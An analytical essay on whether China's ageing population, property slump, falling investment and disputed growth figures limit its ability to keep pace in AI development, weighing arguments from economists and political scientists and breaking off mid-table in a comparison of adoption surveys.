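# Can China's Ageing, Slowing Economy Sustain an AI Race?

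## What AI development needs and how China's economy stands

China has the world's second-largest economy and the only AI industry that rivals the American one in scale. Its companies train and release large models, its manufacturers sell hardware to data centres around the world, and its government steers money towards chips, robots and computing. But its population is shrinking and ageing, its property slump has lasted for years, and its households spend cautiously. Total investment fell in 2025 and faster in 2026. Analysts disagree about how far these weaknesses limit what China can do in AI. They start from different ideas of what AI development needs and what counts as staying in the race, and they do not all trust the same economic data.

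### What large-scale AI development uses up

A large AI model is a program that learns by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts its training data well. Training one takes thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months, and every answer the finished model gives takes more chip time. This processing power is called *compute*.

The chips sit in data centres, which need land, cooling, fast networks and a large, steady supply of electricity. The researchers and engineers who design the models are scarce and can often choose which country to work in. AI companies pay for chips and staff years before their income covers the cost, and they have to keep buying chips because newer ones soon outclass the old. A profitable parent company, shareholders, banks or the state must cover the losses in the meantime. Eventually, the industry needs customers who will pay.

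A weak economy affects some of these inputs more than others. Slow growth has little effect on China's supply of advanced chips, which depends mostly on American export rules and the output of China's own chip factories. It may even make electricity and construction crews easier to find, since a property slump leaves steel mills and cement works with less to do. Demand is more exposed, because manufacturers with falling prices and thin profits have little to spend on AI software. The effect on finance depends on the source of the money. A technology company with large profits from games or online shopping can keep buying servers through a slump, while a city government that used to rely on land sales has to cut back. The central government is still spending. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, lists power grids, data centres and computing capacity among the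 targets of a new state investment programme called Six Networks.

### What "sustaining a race" could mean

There is no agreed definition, and the verdict on China changes with the one chosen.

In the most demanding sense, sustaining an AI race means training the strongest models in the world, or at least holding the lead some of the time. A country that matches the leading models several months late has lost on this definition. Training the strongest models takes the largest concentrations of the best chips, and the amount needed has grown steeply from one generation of models to the next.

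Staying a close second costs less than leading, because a follower can read the leaders' papers, skip the experiments that failed, and train its models on the answers of stronger ones, a technique called distillation. The follower still has to raise its spending as the leaders raise theirs, because on a fixed budget it would fall further behind.

A country could also aim to spread AI through its economy, into factories, hospitals, offices and phones. This doesn't require the best models, but it does require a great deal of compute to serve hundreds of millions of users, and firms with the money and incentive to reorganise their work. BOFIT expects AI to add less to China's overall growth than many hope unless it raises productivity across the whole economy. Weak demand at home does the most damage to this goal, while a shortage of chips mainly hurts the race to build the strongest model.

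### Growth accounting

Economists split a country's growth into parts with a method called growth accounting. It starts from a production function, $Y = A K^{a} L^{1-a}$, where *Y* is output, *K* is the stock of capital (buildings, machines, roads, servers), *L* is labour, and *A* is total factor productivity, meaning whatever lets the same capital and labour produce more. Put into growth rates, the function becomes:

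growth of output = productivity growth + *a* × capital growth + (1 − *a*) × labour growth

The weight *a* measures how strongly output responds to capital. With *a* = 0.5, 1% more capital brings 0.5% more output. Economists usually set *a* equal to capital's share of national income; 0.5 is high for rich countries but common in work on China. Economists can't observe productivity growth directly, so they calculate it by subtracting the other two terms from output growth. Any error in measured output or capital therefore carries over into the productivity estimate.

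If the workforce shrinks by 0.5% a year and *a* = 0.5, annual economic growth falls by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 percentage points. If growth in the capital stock slows from 8% a year to 5%, economic growth falls by 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 points, six times as much.

The capital stock can still grow while investment falls, as long as new investment exceeds the capital lost to wear each year. Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that the capital stock is worth 3.5 years of output, investment equals 40% of output, and wear is 5% a year. New investment adds 11.4% to the stock and wear removes 5%, so capital grows by 6.4%. If investment then falls by 8%, capital still grows by 5.5%. This slows output growth by a little under half a percentage point in the first year, nearly twice the loss from the shrinking workforce, and by more if investment keeps falling.

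BOFIT thinks every term in the formula is slowing China's growth, because the population is ageing rapidly, returns to investment are diminishing and productivity growth is low. It expects the economy to grow by about 4% in 2026, 3½% in 2027 and roughly 3% in 2028.

The growth accounting formula measures capital by value, so a billion yuan of empty flats counts the same as a billion yuan of servers. But a country whose economy grows slowly overall can still build data centres very fast. Growth accounting therefore gives some idea of the income China has to pay for AI, but doesn't show what share of it goes to AI.

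### The economy in late 2026

Output has held up. GDP grew 4.3% year on year in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.5% in the third. Growth over the first nine months was 4.6%, according to *ВВП Китая в третьем квартале 2026 года вырос на 4,5 проц* (2026), a Russian-language bulletin from the state news agency Xinhua. The government's target for the year is 4.5% to 5%. AsiaOne's *China's economy falters as factory output, retail sales undershoot expectations* (2026) reports that October's monthly figures were worse than economists had forecast. The table breaks down fixed-asset investment, China's official monthly measure of spending on buildings, infrastructure and equipment, using figures from Xinhua's *China's fixed-asset investment down 8.1 pct in first 10 months* (2026).

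| Official measure | Period (2026) | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | July–September | +4.5% |
| Industrial output | October | +4.8% |
| Retail sales | October | +0.4% |
| Fixed-asset investment, total | January–October | −8.1% |
| Fixed-asset investment without property | January–October | −5.1% |
| Property investment | January–October | −21.6% |
| Infrastructure investment | January–October | −5.1% |
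| Manufacturing investment | January–October | −2.9% |
| Investment in information services | January–October | +20.5% |
| Investment in chip manufacturing | January–October | +13.8% |

Fixed-asset investment had already fallen 3.8% in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's fixed-asset investment down 3.8 pct in 2025* (2026). OSW, a research centre in Warsaw, says that was the first annual decline on record. Property accounts for a large part of the fall, but investment outside property is also down. Mark Kruger, a former Bank of Canada economist based in Shanghai, gives several causes in Yicai's *Q2 GDP* (2026). The housing bust has spread to suppliers such as steel and cement makers. Local governments have lost land revenue and now use borrowed money to pay down old debts. Since mid-2025 Beijing has also campaigned against *involution* (*neijuan*), ever fiercer competition that lowers everyone's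 returns, and has pressed firms to stop adding capacity, so some of the decline is deliberate. Kruger adds that some of it only reflects comparison with an unusually strong 2025 in industries such as cars.

Household spending is the other weak area. Retail sales grew only 0.6% in July, according to Axios' *The global stakes of China's slowdown* (2026). Yicai's *Consumption, Investment Weakness Hasn't Altered China's Positive Economic Outlook* (2026) reported that officials attributed a poor October to the shifting date of the Mid-Autumn Festival. That explains little of the weakness, because the festival fell in September in 2026 and retail sales grew only 1.1% that month.

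By the start of December, only business surveys were available for November. Xinhua's *China's manufacturing PMI edges up as production returns to expansion* (2026) put the official manufacturing purchasing managers' index at 49.4, and a reading below 50 means contraction. The production index rose to 50.5 while new orders stayed at 49.4. The index of factory-gate prices fell 5.4 points to 46.3, partly because oil and metals had become cheaper. High-tech manufacturing, at 50.9, expanded for the 22nd month in a row. Factories also cut jobs, with the employment index at 48.3, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China's factory activity remains in contraction* (2026).

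Exports fill much of the gap between what China makes and what it buys, and the worldwide construction of AI data centres has boosted them greatly. Higher prices explain part of the boom. BOFIT's *China's GDP growth slows in second quarter* (2026) calculated that the value of microchip exports in June rose 120% from a year earlier, while the volume rose just 5.1%. Chip imports also rose, reaching $170 billion in the second quarter, 65% more than a year earlier, according to Yicai's table. That figure is a poor guide to China's own compute, because Chinese factories build many imported chips into goods for export.

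Credit in China is cheap, but few want to borrow. Total debt passed 300% of GDP in 2025, double its 2008 level, and lending dropped sharply in the first half of 2026 despite low interest rates, according to the *China Bulletin* (2026) of the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress. BOFIT concludes that weak demand holds the economy back more than the cost of borrowing does. In these conditions, an AI company with a credible project is likely to have more trouble finding customers than getting a loan. Axios describes a similar dilemma for the government, which needs households to spend more to revive the economy but must put still more resources into production to compete in AI.

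### The dispute over official growth

All these growth rates depend on data from China's National Bureau of Statistics, which many economists outside China doubt. The bureau's *Preliminary Accounting Results of GDP for the Fourth Quarter and Full Year* put 2025 growth at 5.0% and GDP at 140.2 trillion yuan. The bureau measures GDP from the production side. It estimates the value each sector adds, then removes the effect of price changes, mostly by dividing by a price index or tracking physical volumes.

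*China's Economy*, a report by the research firm Rhodium Group (Rosen, Wright and colleagues, 2025), estimates that the economy grew by between 2.5% and 3.0% in 2025. It works from the spending side and rebuilds each component from other data: household consumption from retail sales adjusted for prices; government consumption from Ministry of Finance budget figures; net exports from trade data and trade price indices; and investment from the fixed-asset series, housing data and credit. The table shows how many percentage points each component added to growth in 2025. The official column covers January to September, and Rhodium inferred its split between household and government consumption because the bureau does not publish one.

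| Component | Official | Rosen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Household consumption | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Government consumption | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Investment | 0.9 | −1.2 to −0.7 |
| Net exports | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Total growth | 5.2 | 2.5 to 3.0 |

Investment accounts for about three-quarters of the disagreement. Fixed-asset investment fell about 8% in the third quarter of 2025, yet the official accounts show investment adding 0.9 percentage points to growth that quarter. Rosen and colleagues say this makes no sense and that the bureau has never explained it. They also point to new housing starts, down more than 75% from their 2021 peak, and to record-low credit growth. They know of no economy that grew 5% a year through years of persistent deflation, and by late 2025 Chinese prices had been falling for ten quarters. Adding up their corrections since 2022, they estimate that real GDP is about 11%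 below the official level.

Defenders of the official data reply that the two investment measures cover different things. Fixed-asset investment is in current prices, includes the cost of land and leaves out inventories. Gross capital formation, the measure used in GDP, adjusts for prices, excludes land and includes inventories. When land sales collapse, fixed-asset investment can therefore fall much further than construction does. Yicai considers this the most likely explanation and adds that firms have been restocking with imported goods, which raises the GDP measure. Rosen and colleagues accept that the definitions differ but doubt that the differences are large enough to explain the gap. The restocking is also little comfort, since BOFIT observes that Chinese firms often build up stock when demand is weak, and unsold goods count as investment without adding to a country's capacity to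 produce. Still, BOFIT's breakdown for the first half of 2026 gives the defenders some support, as spending on construction and installation fell 8% while spending on equipment rose 8%.

The fixed-asset investment series behind most of Rhodium's case may also be unreliable. Rosen and colleagues themselves note that it had overstated investment before, and that it fell so fast in 2025 as to cast doubt on its reliability. OSW suggests that part of the 2025 decline may have been a correction of earlier overstatement. If so, investment fell less in 2025 than the series implies.

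Other defenders test official growth against outside indicators. *Is China Really Growing at 5 Percent?* (Barcelona, Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues, 2025), by four economists at the US Federal Reserve, uses a statistical model to extract the common movement from many series, including industrial production, retail sales, property data and other countries' records of their imports from China. The resulting indicator can expose problems in the official figures. It fell by 5 percentage points between early 2014 and early 2015, when official growth barely moved. From 2020 to the end of 2024, however, it followed the official figure closely, at around 5% in the latest quarters. For Yicai's *Can We Really Believe China's GDP Numbers?* (2025), Kruger built a simpler proxy from trade reported by about a hundred partner countries and a private survey of service firms. Fitted to data up to 2023, it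 predicted average growth of 5.7% over the next six quarters, compared with an official 5.1%.

Both tests could detect smoothing in official GDP, but neither would easily detect growth overstated by two percentage points every year. Barcelona and colleagues assume that official GDP is informative about the long-run trend and look for errors in the fluctuations around it, while Yicai's proxy takes its average growth rate from the official series. A proxy based largely on trade will also look healthy when exports boom while construction slumps, as happened in 2025. The Federal Reserve study ends before the year the two investment measures diverged.

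BOFIT's *Official figures on track to meet China's GDP target* (2025) accepts the official figure for GDP in current prices and questions only the adjustment for inflation. BOFIT builds seven alternative price indices using two methods, calculates real growth with each and averages the results. According to Econbrowser's *Official GDP vs. Alternatives* (2026), the average for 2025 as a whole was roughly one percentage point below the official 5%. The individual estimates vary widely. For the third quarter of 2025, one method gave 3.5% and the other 5.7%. For the second quarter of 2026, the estimates ranged from 1.2% to 4.7%, with an average of 3.1%. BOFIT's *Slight rise in China's official 3Q growth figure* (2026) put third-quarter growth more than a percentage point below the official 4.5%.

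It is probably safest to assume growth of about 4% in 2025 and somewhat less in 2026, give or take about a percentage point or more. The difference matters most over long periods. An economy grows 63% in ten years at 5% a year but only 34% at 3%, which leaves less to spend on pensions, debts and data centres. It matters less for AI in the short run. If BOFIT is right, the error is in the price adjustment and doesn't change how many yuan companies and tax offices have. If Rosen and colleagues are right, the missing output is mostly investment, with property at the centre of the slump, and would not have been used to train AI models.

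Some argue that poor demand, falling investment and rising debt will eventually leave China's AI industry short of customers and money. Others answer that AI takes up a small part of a very large economy, and that the state and the biggest technology companies can pay for it at 3% growth as well as at 5%. A third view is that access to advanced processors is the *binding constraint*, the limit that currently holds down output, so easing any other limit would change little.

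## The case that a weak economy will hold China back

Di Guo and Chenggang Xu, two economists at Stanford, make the broadest version of this argument in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* (2026). They say that every industrial revolution so far began under advanced democratic capitalism, and that this was no accident. An industrial revolution takes a long series of inventions, each building on earlier ones and each needing funding. Entrepreneurs need courts that protect property and enforce contracts, investors who accept risk, and customers rich enough to keep buying new products.

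Guo and Xu begin their argument about demand with labour costs. American workers are expensive, so firms in every American industry have a reason to pay for automation. Chinese firms, by contrast, face weak demand, too much capacity and falling prices. Customers' subscriptions also pay for the compute needed for further development, and their conversations with a chatbot supply data for improving it. In 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had 800 million weekly users and revenue of $12 billion. The leading Chinese models had between 10 and 150 million monthly users each and charged them little or nothing.

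State money can fill the gap for a while. Guo and Xu accept that a party in command of banks, universities and firms can produce an occasional triumph, such as the chatbot that the Chinese startup DeepSeek released in early 2025. They compare it to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that beat the United States into orbit in 1957. The Soviet bloc later fell far behind in computing, and Guo and Xu think China's debt-financed drive for AI and chips has the same flaw, which economists call a soft budget constraint. When an enterprise expects the state to cover its losses, nobody has much reason to stop a failing project.

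Xu helped develop the theory behind this. *Innovation and Bureaucracy Under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints* (Qian and Xu, 1998) presents a model in which nobody knows in advance which research projects will succeed. Investors who can commit to cutting off failures will start many projects and keep the good ones. A state that cannot make that commitment has to rely on officials to choose projects beforehand, and they cause delays and reject some of the best ideas. The harm is greatest where little is known at the outset and early research is cheap. Qian and Xu use this to explain why centralised economies did badly in computers but much better in nuclear technology and aerospace. *Disruptive Innovation and R&D Ownership Structures of the Firm* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2020) cites the Hungarian economist János Kornai, who listed 87 revolutionary innovations since the birth of the Soviet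 Union and traced 86 of them to capitalist economies.

Garcia Herrero argues in *China's Dual Economy* that Beijing doesn't simply raise demand because weak household spending is part of how China pays for its technology. The country saves around 44% of its GDP, controls on moving money abroad keep the savings in Chinese banks, and the banks pay savers little and lend to industries the state favours. Wage growth in private urban firms fell from over 8% a year before the pandemic to 1.7% in 2024, and AI could make this worse by helping firms cut staff. Yanmei Xie, an analyst interviewed in *China's economic challenges* (Browne, 2026), expects an AI boom to deepen deflation, since any sector the state favours in China tends to end in a price war.

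### A shrinking surplus

The political scientist Michael Beckley and the historian Hal Brands reach a similar conclusion. In their "peak China" thesis, they argue that China's power relative to the United States has stopped rising and will soon fall. In *The Stagnant Order and the End of Rising Powers*, Beckley (2025) measures power by net resources, which are what a country has left after providing for its people, keeping its economy running and securing its territory. By his count, the side with more net resources won 70% of disputes, 80% of wars and every great-power rivalry of the past two centuries.

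Beckley expects China's surplus to shrink for several reasons. The country will lose about 240 million working-age people over the next 25 years, roughly a quarter of the total, while pension costs rise. Its debts are large and growing. It uses two to three times as much capital and four times as much labour as the United States to produce each unit of output. The industries Beijing favours are too small to make up for the decline in property. Electric vehicles, batteries and renewables together contributed barely 3.5% of GDP in 2023.

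The forecast of relative decline has been right so far, at least in dollars. Beckley puts China's GDP at 70% of American GDP in 2020 and 64% in 2024. China's share of the world economy peaked at 18.5% in 2021 and has fallen to 16.7% on the latest official data, according to *China's Moment of Weakness* (2026), an article from Rhodium Group. But these ratios depend on prices and exchange rates as well as production. China's official growth rate was higher than America's for most of this period, while Chinese prices stagnated and American prices jumped. Dollar GDP is the right measure of China's ability to buy imported chips, but it understates what China can spend on engineers, electricity and construction, which it pays for in yuan at Chinese prices.

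Supporters and critics of the thesis both tend to miss its implication that a slowing China should spend more on AI for some years. In *The Peril of Peaking Powers*, Beckley argues that the danger comes from countries that grew fast for a long time and then slowed, because they still have the means to act and now have a motive. He told Tufts Now (2026) that slowing powers "pump more money into strategic industries and the military", and he counts China's subsidised exports and its pressure on Taiwan as examples. This pattern fits 2026, when investment in information services and chip factories rose while total investment fell.

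This makes the thesis hard to test. Rising AI spending fits the early stage of decline and falling spending would fit the later one, so without a date for when spending starts to fall, almost any figure fits the thesis. The economics writer Noah Smith (2026) at least gives a rough date in *China is quietly looking weaker*. He expects no decline within the next few years but thinks China may be stumbling in ways that will show in a decade or two.

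Garcia Herrero estimates that Chinese AI investment, public and private, is on course to exceed $100 billion in 2026. That is about half a percent of GDP, small enough for a government to protect through a long period of tight budgets. Even *China's Moment of Weakness* concedes that budgets can always put technology first, although it predicts that the total available will shrink.

### Industrial revolutions without democracy

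Guo and Xu's historical claim is too strong as stated. Imperial Germany's chancellor answered to the emperor, not the elected parliament, yet by 1900 German firms led the world in synthetic dyes and were among the leaders in electrical engineering. These were core industries of the second industrial revolution, so Germany was doing more than catching up by copying British inventions. Britain allowed only a small minority of men to vote when its first cotton mills opened. Only about three industrial revolutions have occurred, which is little evidence for a law of history.

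It is easier to defend a narrower claim about private enterprise and the institutions that support it, rather than about elections. Imperial Germany had private companies, secure property, working courts and strong universities. Kornai's count compares capitalist economies, democratic or not, with state-owned ones, so it also supports Guo and Xu on private enterprise but provides little evidence about elections.

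China's position on this narrower test is mixed. The party controls the courts and can force any private firm to obey. But the political scientist Jennifer Lind argues in Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025) that the party learned to allow enough freedom for innovation while keeping political control. It tolerated a large private sector, built good universities and let scientists join research networks abroad. In 2025 China entered the top ten of the Global Innovation Index, a ranking of countries' innovative capacity, ahead of Germany, France and Japan. Lind accepts that falling margins and weak productivity are real problems, but replies that observers have wrongly predicted since the 1990s that authoritarian rule would stop China from innovating.

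### Growth while prices fall

Guo and Xu also call deflation "fundamentally incompatible with any industrial revolution", but the late nineteenth century is a clear counterexample. In *Good versus Bad Deflation* (2004), Bordo, Landon-Lane and Redish studied the United States, Britain and Germany between 1880 and 1913. Prices fell until the mid-1890s, by 1% to 3% a year in most countries, while technology advanced quickly and incomes rose. They used a statistical model to separate the effects of rising production, a limited money supply and other changes in demand. Scarce money pushed prices down but had little effect on output, so they judged this deflation to have been mostly "good".

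The pattern holds more widely. *The costs of deflations* (Borio, Erdem and colleagues, 2015) compared years of rising and falling consumer prices in up to 38 economies. The table gives average growth in output per person.

| Period | Years of falling prices | Years of rising prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1870–1913 | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| 1920–1938 | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| 1947–2013 | 3.2% | 2.7% |

Only the period that includes the Great Depression shows a large gap. *Deflation and Depression* (Kehoe and Atkeson, 2004) likewise found virtually no link between the two outside the 1930s in more than a century of data from 17 countries. In China, prices fell for a time around the turn of the century, and the country's fastest growth came afterward.

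This weakens Guo and Xu's version of the claim, but the same research supports a better one. Borio and colleagues found that falling property prices do much more damage than falling consumer prices, and that the worst combination is a property slump and high private debt. China has both, and Ning Zhu, a finance professor in Shanghai, told Browne that property prices were about 40% below their peak.

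Prices are falling partly because solar panels and batteries have become cheaper to make, which is benign. But slowing wages and weak demand for loans suggest that much of the rest of the fall comes from people and firms spending too little. *China's economy has finally turned the corner* (Jia and Jiang, 2026) reports that two Chinese economists at the think tank China Finance 40 Forum, Guo Kai and Zhu He, believe overcapacity and the property slump had begun to clear by April. The autumn's figures for retail sales and property investment give little support to this view.

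So deflation doesn't rule out an industrial revolution, but a property bust among indebted households and firms probably means years of slow growth and cautious customers. Caixin Global's *China must look beyond AI to fix its deep macroeconomic flaws* (2026) draws a similarly limited conclusion, treating China as the world's second AI power but denying that AI will cure deflation or weak demand.

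### How far China resembles the Soviet Union

Beckley describes the Soviet economy as "islands of excellence in a sea of stagnation". The Soviet Union spent nearly twice as large a share of GDP on research as the United States and employed nearly twice as many scientists and engineers, but it still fell behind. China has some of the same problems. Garcia Herrero reports that over 12% of Chinese listed companies could not cover their interest payments in 2024, more than double the global average. In green technology, the share was close to a third. Local governments keep many of these firms in business with subsidies and credit, an example of the soft budget constraint.

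But Guo and colleagues built their theory for an economy in which the state owns everything. They treat all Soviet enterprises as divisions of a single firm, with few parallel experiments and very weak competition. In China, by contrast, dozens of firms enter each promising industry and compete until none of them makes money. The state is bad at closing the losers, as the theory predicts, but many rival projects get started and the best become very good.

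Exports are the other large difference between China and the Soviet Union, which mostly exported oil, gas and other raw materials. China sold some $3.8 trillion of goods abroad in 2025, according to *China's Moment of Weakness*, and foreign customers buy its cars and batteries by choice rather than to meet a plan. Private exporters such as the carmaker BYD have to match foreign competitors on quality, and they bring in the foreign currency that pays for imported equipment. But China now relies on other countries to keep buying, and several are raising tariffs.

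China's economy is also much larger relative to America's than the Soviet Union's was. Lind points out that Soviet GDP never reached half of the American level, whereas China's already equals America's by some measures. China also devotes a smaller share of its output to the race. By most Western estimates, the Soviet military took more than a tenth of national output, compared with roughly half a percent for Chinese AI.

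AI is hard to place in Qian and Xu's distinction between computers and aerospace because it has features of both. Training a large model costs a great deal at the start, and developers have a fair idea of what they will get. Guo and Xu themselves stress that American models kept improving in line with the *scaling law*, the pattern that performance rises with compute and data. Under the 1998 theory, a centralised system handles this kind of project tolerably well. Finding a new method, or a product that people will pay for, is much more like work in the early computer industry.

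### Leading a revolution and keeping up in AI

Guo and Xu claim that China cannot lead an AI-driven industrial revolution. Even if they are right, China could stay a close second in building models. The Soviet Union matched America's nuclear arsenal for decades with an economy less than half the size. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *China's AI Implementation Gap* that leading an industrial revolution depends on spreading a technology through the whole economy, and that China is weaker at this than at invention, judging by its slow adoption of earlier information technologies. Weak demand hinders that spread far more than it hinders a few laboratories training a strong model.

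A country that fails to spread AI could eventually run out of money to build it, if only paying customers can finance each larger generation of models. This would not happen if the state or profits from other businesses could cover the cost for long enough.

Guo and Xu put the American share of the world's AI computing power at 75% and China's at 15%, and blame the gap on both export controls and a lack of funding. Beckley says China's share halved after Washington restricted chip sales in 2022. The timing suggests that the restrictions reduced China's share more than the weak economy did, so the gap is not strong evidence that the economy is holding China back.

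The case that the economy is the real limit would be stronger if technology companies cut their data-centre budgets for lack of cash, or left finished data centres idle for lack of customers. It would also be stronger if investment in information services started to fall along with other investment, or if Beijing trimmed its science budget to pay for pensions. It would be weaker if paid use of AI in China kept growing through another two or three years of flat retail sales, or if Chinese models stayed as close to American ones as they are now while the economy grew at 3%.

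While advanced chips remain scarce, slower progress in Chinese models could be due to either the shortage or the weak economy. The best test would come if looser American rules or better Chinese factories made chips easier to get. If Chinese companies then bought all they could, that would show that a lack of money or customers had not been holding them back, but if chips went unsold, Guo and Xu would have a much stronger case.

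## The case that China can keep going despite slow growth

Guo and Xu see thin profits, excess capacity and dependence on state money as weaknesses for China. Some writers who expect China to keep going see these as strengths, while others think they matter little because AI spending is still so small relative to the economy. No past case is similar enough to settle the question. The political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang, quoted in the Asia Global Institute's *China is innovative. Its economy is a mess. Which will win out?* (2026), points out that Japan did not increase its commitment to state-led innovation when its economy stagnated in the 1990s, whereas China is doing so during a slump and a local debt crisis.

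### Cheap machines and fast adoption

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in *China overcapacity boosts AI adoption, innovation* (2026) that overcapacity, usually seen as a weakness, gives China an advantage in AI. China rewards local officials for investment and output rather than returns, state banks keep lending, and every provincial government wants its own leading company in each favoured industry. The resulting glut makes machines cheap, so people and firms adopt them sooner. The machines collect data, which engineers use to improve the AI that runs them. Zhang thinks the country that puts AI into the most products and services will win the race, even if another country has better models.

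Cars are her main example. More than 60% of the electric vehicles sold in China have driver-assistance features, often at no extra charge, and each car records its sensor data and the driver's reactions. Chinese factories install about 280,000 industrial robots a year, roughly half the world total, and domestic firms make nearly 60% of them. DJI, the largest maker of civilian drones, recently cut prices by more than 20% in its Chinese online stores. The company says its drones now spray about a third of the country's farmland.

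These figures show that machines spread quickly in China, but they are weaker evidence about AI. A robot that welds the same seam all day can run on a fixed program and yields little useful training data. Footage from cars helps to train driving systems, but does little for a model that writes software or answers legal questions. Even with plenty of footage, companies need chips to turn it into a better driving system. Zhang herself accepts that China trails the United States in cutting-edge models.

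Zhang's argument also relies on a glut that Beijing is trying to end. If the campaign against involution succeeds, car and drone prices will fall more slowly. The surviving firms might then earn more and spend more on research, but that would be a different route to success from the one she describes.

### From electric cars to AI models

Zhang extended the argument to AI companies in an article with Alex Yang, a professor at London Business School. Yang and Zhang (2026) compare the Chinese state to a platform company like Apple, which sets the rules and lets other firms compete. On this view, an individual firm's profits matter less than the gains to the whole system from lower costs and faster learning. Price wars wrecked profit margins in solar panels and electric vehicles, yet China now controls over 80% of the solar-panel supply chain and BYD has overtaken Tesla as the largest maker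 of electric vehicles. Yang and Zhang see AI following a similar path, in which firms struggle financially but publish their models openly and narrow the gap with American laboratories.

AI companies, however, face different economics from carmakers, whose cost per car falls as they make more and whose buyers all pay. Peng Wensheng, then chief economist of the investment bank CICC, stressed in Caixin's *AI投资热* (2026) that large models need heavy, continuing investment to stay at the front. Caixin's English summary of his commentary adds that keeping level with rivals takes exponentially more resources. Every answer also uses compute, so a price war that brings in millions of non-paying users raises an AI company's bills just when it needs money for the next model.

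Duplication also does more harm in AI than in carmaking. Dozens of laboratories training similar models divide up scarce advanced chips, whereas dozens of carmakers building similar factories waste steel, land and credit, which China has in abundance.

Success in electric vehicles also didn't produce much money for research. The industry's total profits fell by 33% between 2017 and 2024, according to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. Dan Wang, a research fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, and Arthur Kroeber, founder of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics, are optimistic about Chinese technology. But they admit in *The Real China Model* (2025) that thin margins leave manufacturers less to spend on research and development.

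The analogy works best for products that resemble cars, such as robots, drones and driverless taxis. Baidu received China's first permits for fully driverless commercial taxis in 2022, and within three years Chinese firms had taken such services to more than 20 cities at home and to markets in the Middle East and Europe. The analogy also suggests that China will be good at selling cheap versions of existing AI abilities, but it gives little reason to expect China to build the strongest models. Yang and Zhang themselves think the United States may keep its lead if the goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.

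### How far half a percent of GDP can stretch

In *NYT Tells Us China's Economy is Crashing, Again*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) responds to a newspaper article that linked China's progress in AI to its slump, and rejects the idea that AI is draining the rest of the economy. He argues that an economy with falling prices and too few buyers has idle resources, and that a government that prints its own currency can spend more until inflation becomes a problem. Baker wants that money to go to pensions and health care, but the same reasoning applies to data centres. It applies only to things China can make for itself, and printing yuan doesn't give China the ability to make advanced chips.

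China's AI spending is still small relative to its economy. Bank of America analysts expected Chinese AI capital expenditure to reach 700 billion yuan ($98 billion) in 2025, according to The Daily Star's *China’s slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing*. That is 0.5% of official GDP, about the same share as in Garcia Herrero's estimate for 2026. If the share stayed there, AI spending would rise by 28% over five years if the economy grew at 5% a year, and by 16% if it grew at 3%. Beijing could make up for that difference several times over by raising the share to 1%.

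This works only if the spending needed rises slowly. The table shows the share of GDP China would have to spend after five years if 0.5% is enough today to keep it a close second and that amount grows at a steady rate.

| Annual growth in necessary AI spending | Economy grows 5% a year | Economy grows 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| 100% | 12.5% | 13.8% |

China's growth rate makes little difference in any row, so the optimists are right that slow growth alone won't leave AI short of money. The growth in AI's costs matters far more. Wang and Kroeber put the subsidies, cheap credit and tax breaks behind Made in China 2025, the country's main industrial programme, at 1% to 2% of GDP a year. If AI's costs grew 25% a year, they would take up about the same share of GDP, and at 100% a year they would take up a share like the Soviet military's. Matching the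 United States would already be expensive. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that the four largest American cloud companies have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. That is a little over 3% of China's GDP.

A small share doesn't prove that more money is available, either. Peng attributes China's low AI spending to American export controls, cautious stock markets, low wages that weaken the case for automation, and poor demand after the property slump. Most of these are features of the economy. The share is therefore small partly because the economy is weak, which weakens the argument that a small share makes that weakness harmless.

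### Peng's case for public money

Peng concludes that the state should pay. AI creates more value than its developers can capture, because much of the benefit goes to the firms and people who use it. Suppose a data centre costs 100 yuan to build and run, earns its owner 80 yuan and saves its users another 50. No private investor would build it at a 20-yuan loss, although the country would gain 30 yuan overall.

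Peng thinks that overexcited stock market investors in the United States fund projects that more sober investors would refuse. China currently has no such market, so he wants state funds and bank credit to finance computing centres, backed by looser monetary policy. He accepts that some projects will be wasteful or redundant, but considers that a smaller danger than falling behind for good.

The reasoning is sound, and governments fund basic science on the same grounds. But it doesn't establish how much Beijing should spend, or whether the money should go to training larger models or to helping hospitals and factories use existing ones. Some of the benefits can also go to other countries. CSIS notes that Airbnb, an American company, runs part of its customer service on Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Chinese firms likewise learn from American research they didn't pay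 for, which is a reason to let the Americans spend first. Public funding also raises Qian and Xu's problem again, because officials would have to choose the projects.

Peng therefore only partly supports the view that China will keep going despite slow growth. He believes it could afford to keep up, but he wrote in July because he thought it was failing to do so. The summary mentions signs that investment was about to recover, but in November Peng (2026), in *AI创新融资观察*, described continuing concern that too little Chinese investment would widen the gap between the two countries' models.

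### A cheaper race

China may not need to match American spending. CSIS's Richard Gray and Michael Gary describe a Chinese strategy that combines narrower investments in manufacturing and consumer products with *open models*, which anyone can download and adapt. The idea is that a model suited to a particular commercial task will pay off sooner than a larger, more general one, and that low prices will win customers in developing countries.

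So far China has achieved a lot with less money. Lee's *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7% in March 2026, although private AI investment was 20 times larger in the United States. Peng's *AI经济学的思考框架* (2026) puts the usual estimate of China's lag at several months. The 20-fold figure exaggerates the difference in spending because it leaves out Chinese state funding. *China wants chips, US needs power* (The Star, 2026) cites a CICC note that counted both public and private money and found that the United States had still spent more than three times as much on AI in recent years, $563 billion against China's $165 billion.

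Part of the saving comes from following, which works only as long as someone else keeps building stronger models.

It is also unclear whether low prices have made AI more widely used in China than in the United States. Gray and Gary compare three surveys: one by the software company SAS and a research firm, one by the consultancy McKinsey, and one by Microsoft. McKinsey's figures cover Greater China and North America.

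| Survey | What it measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
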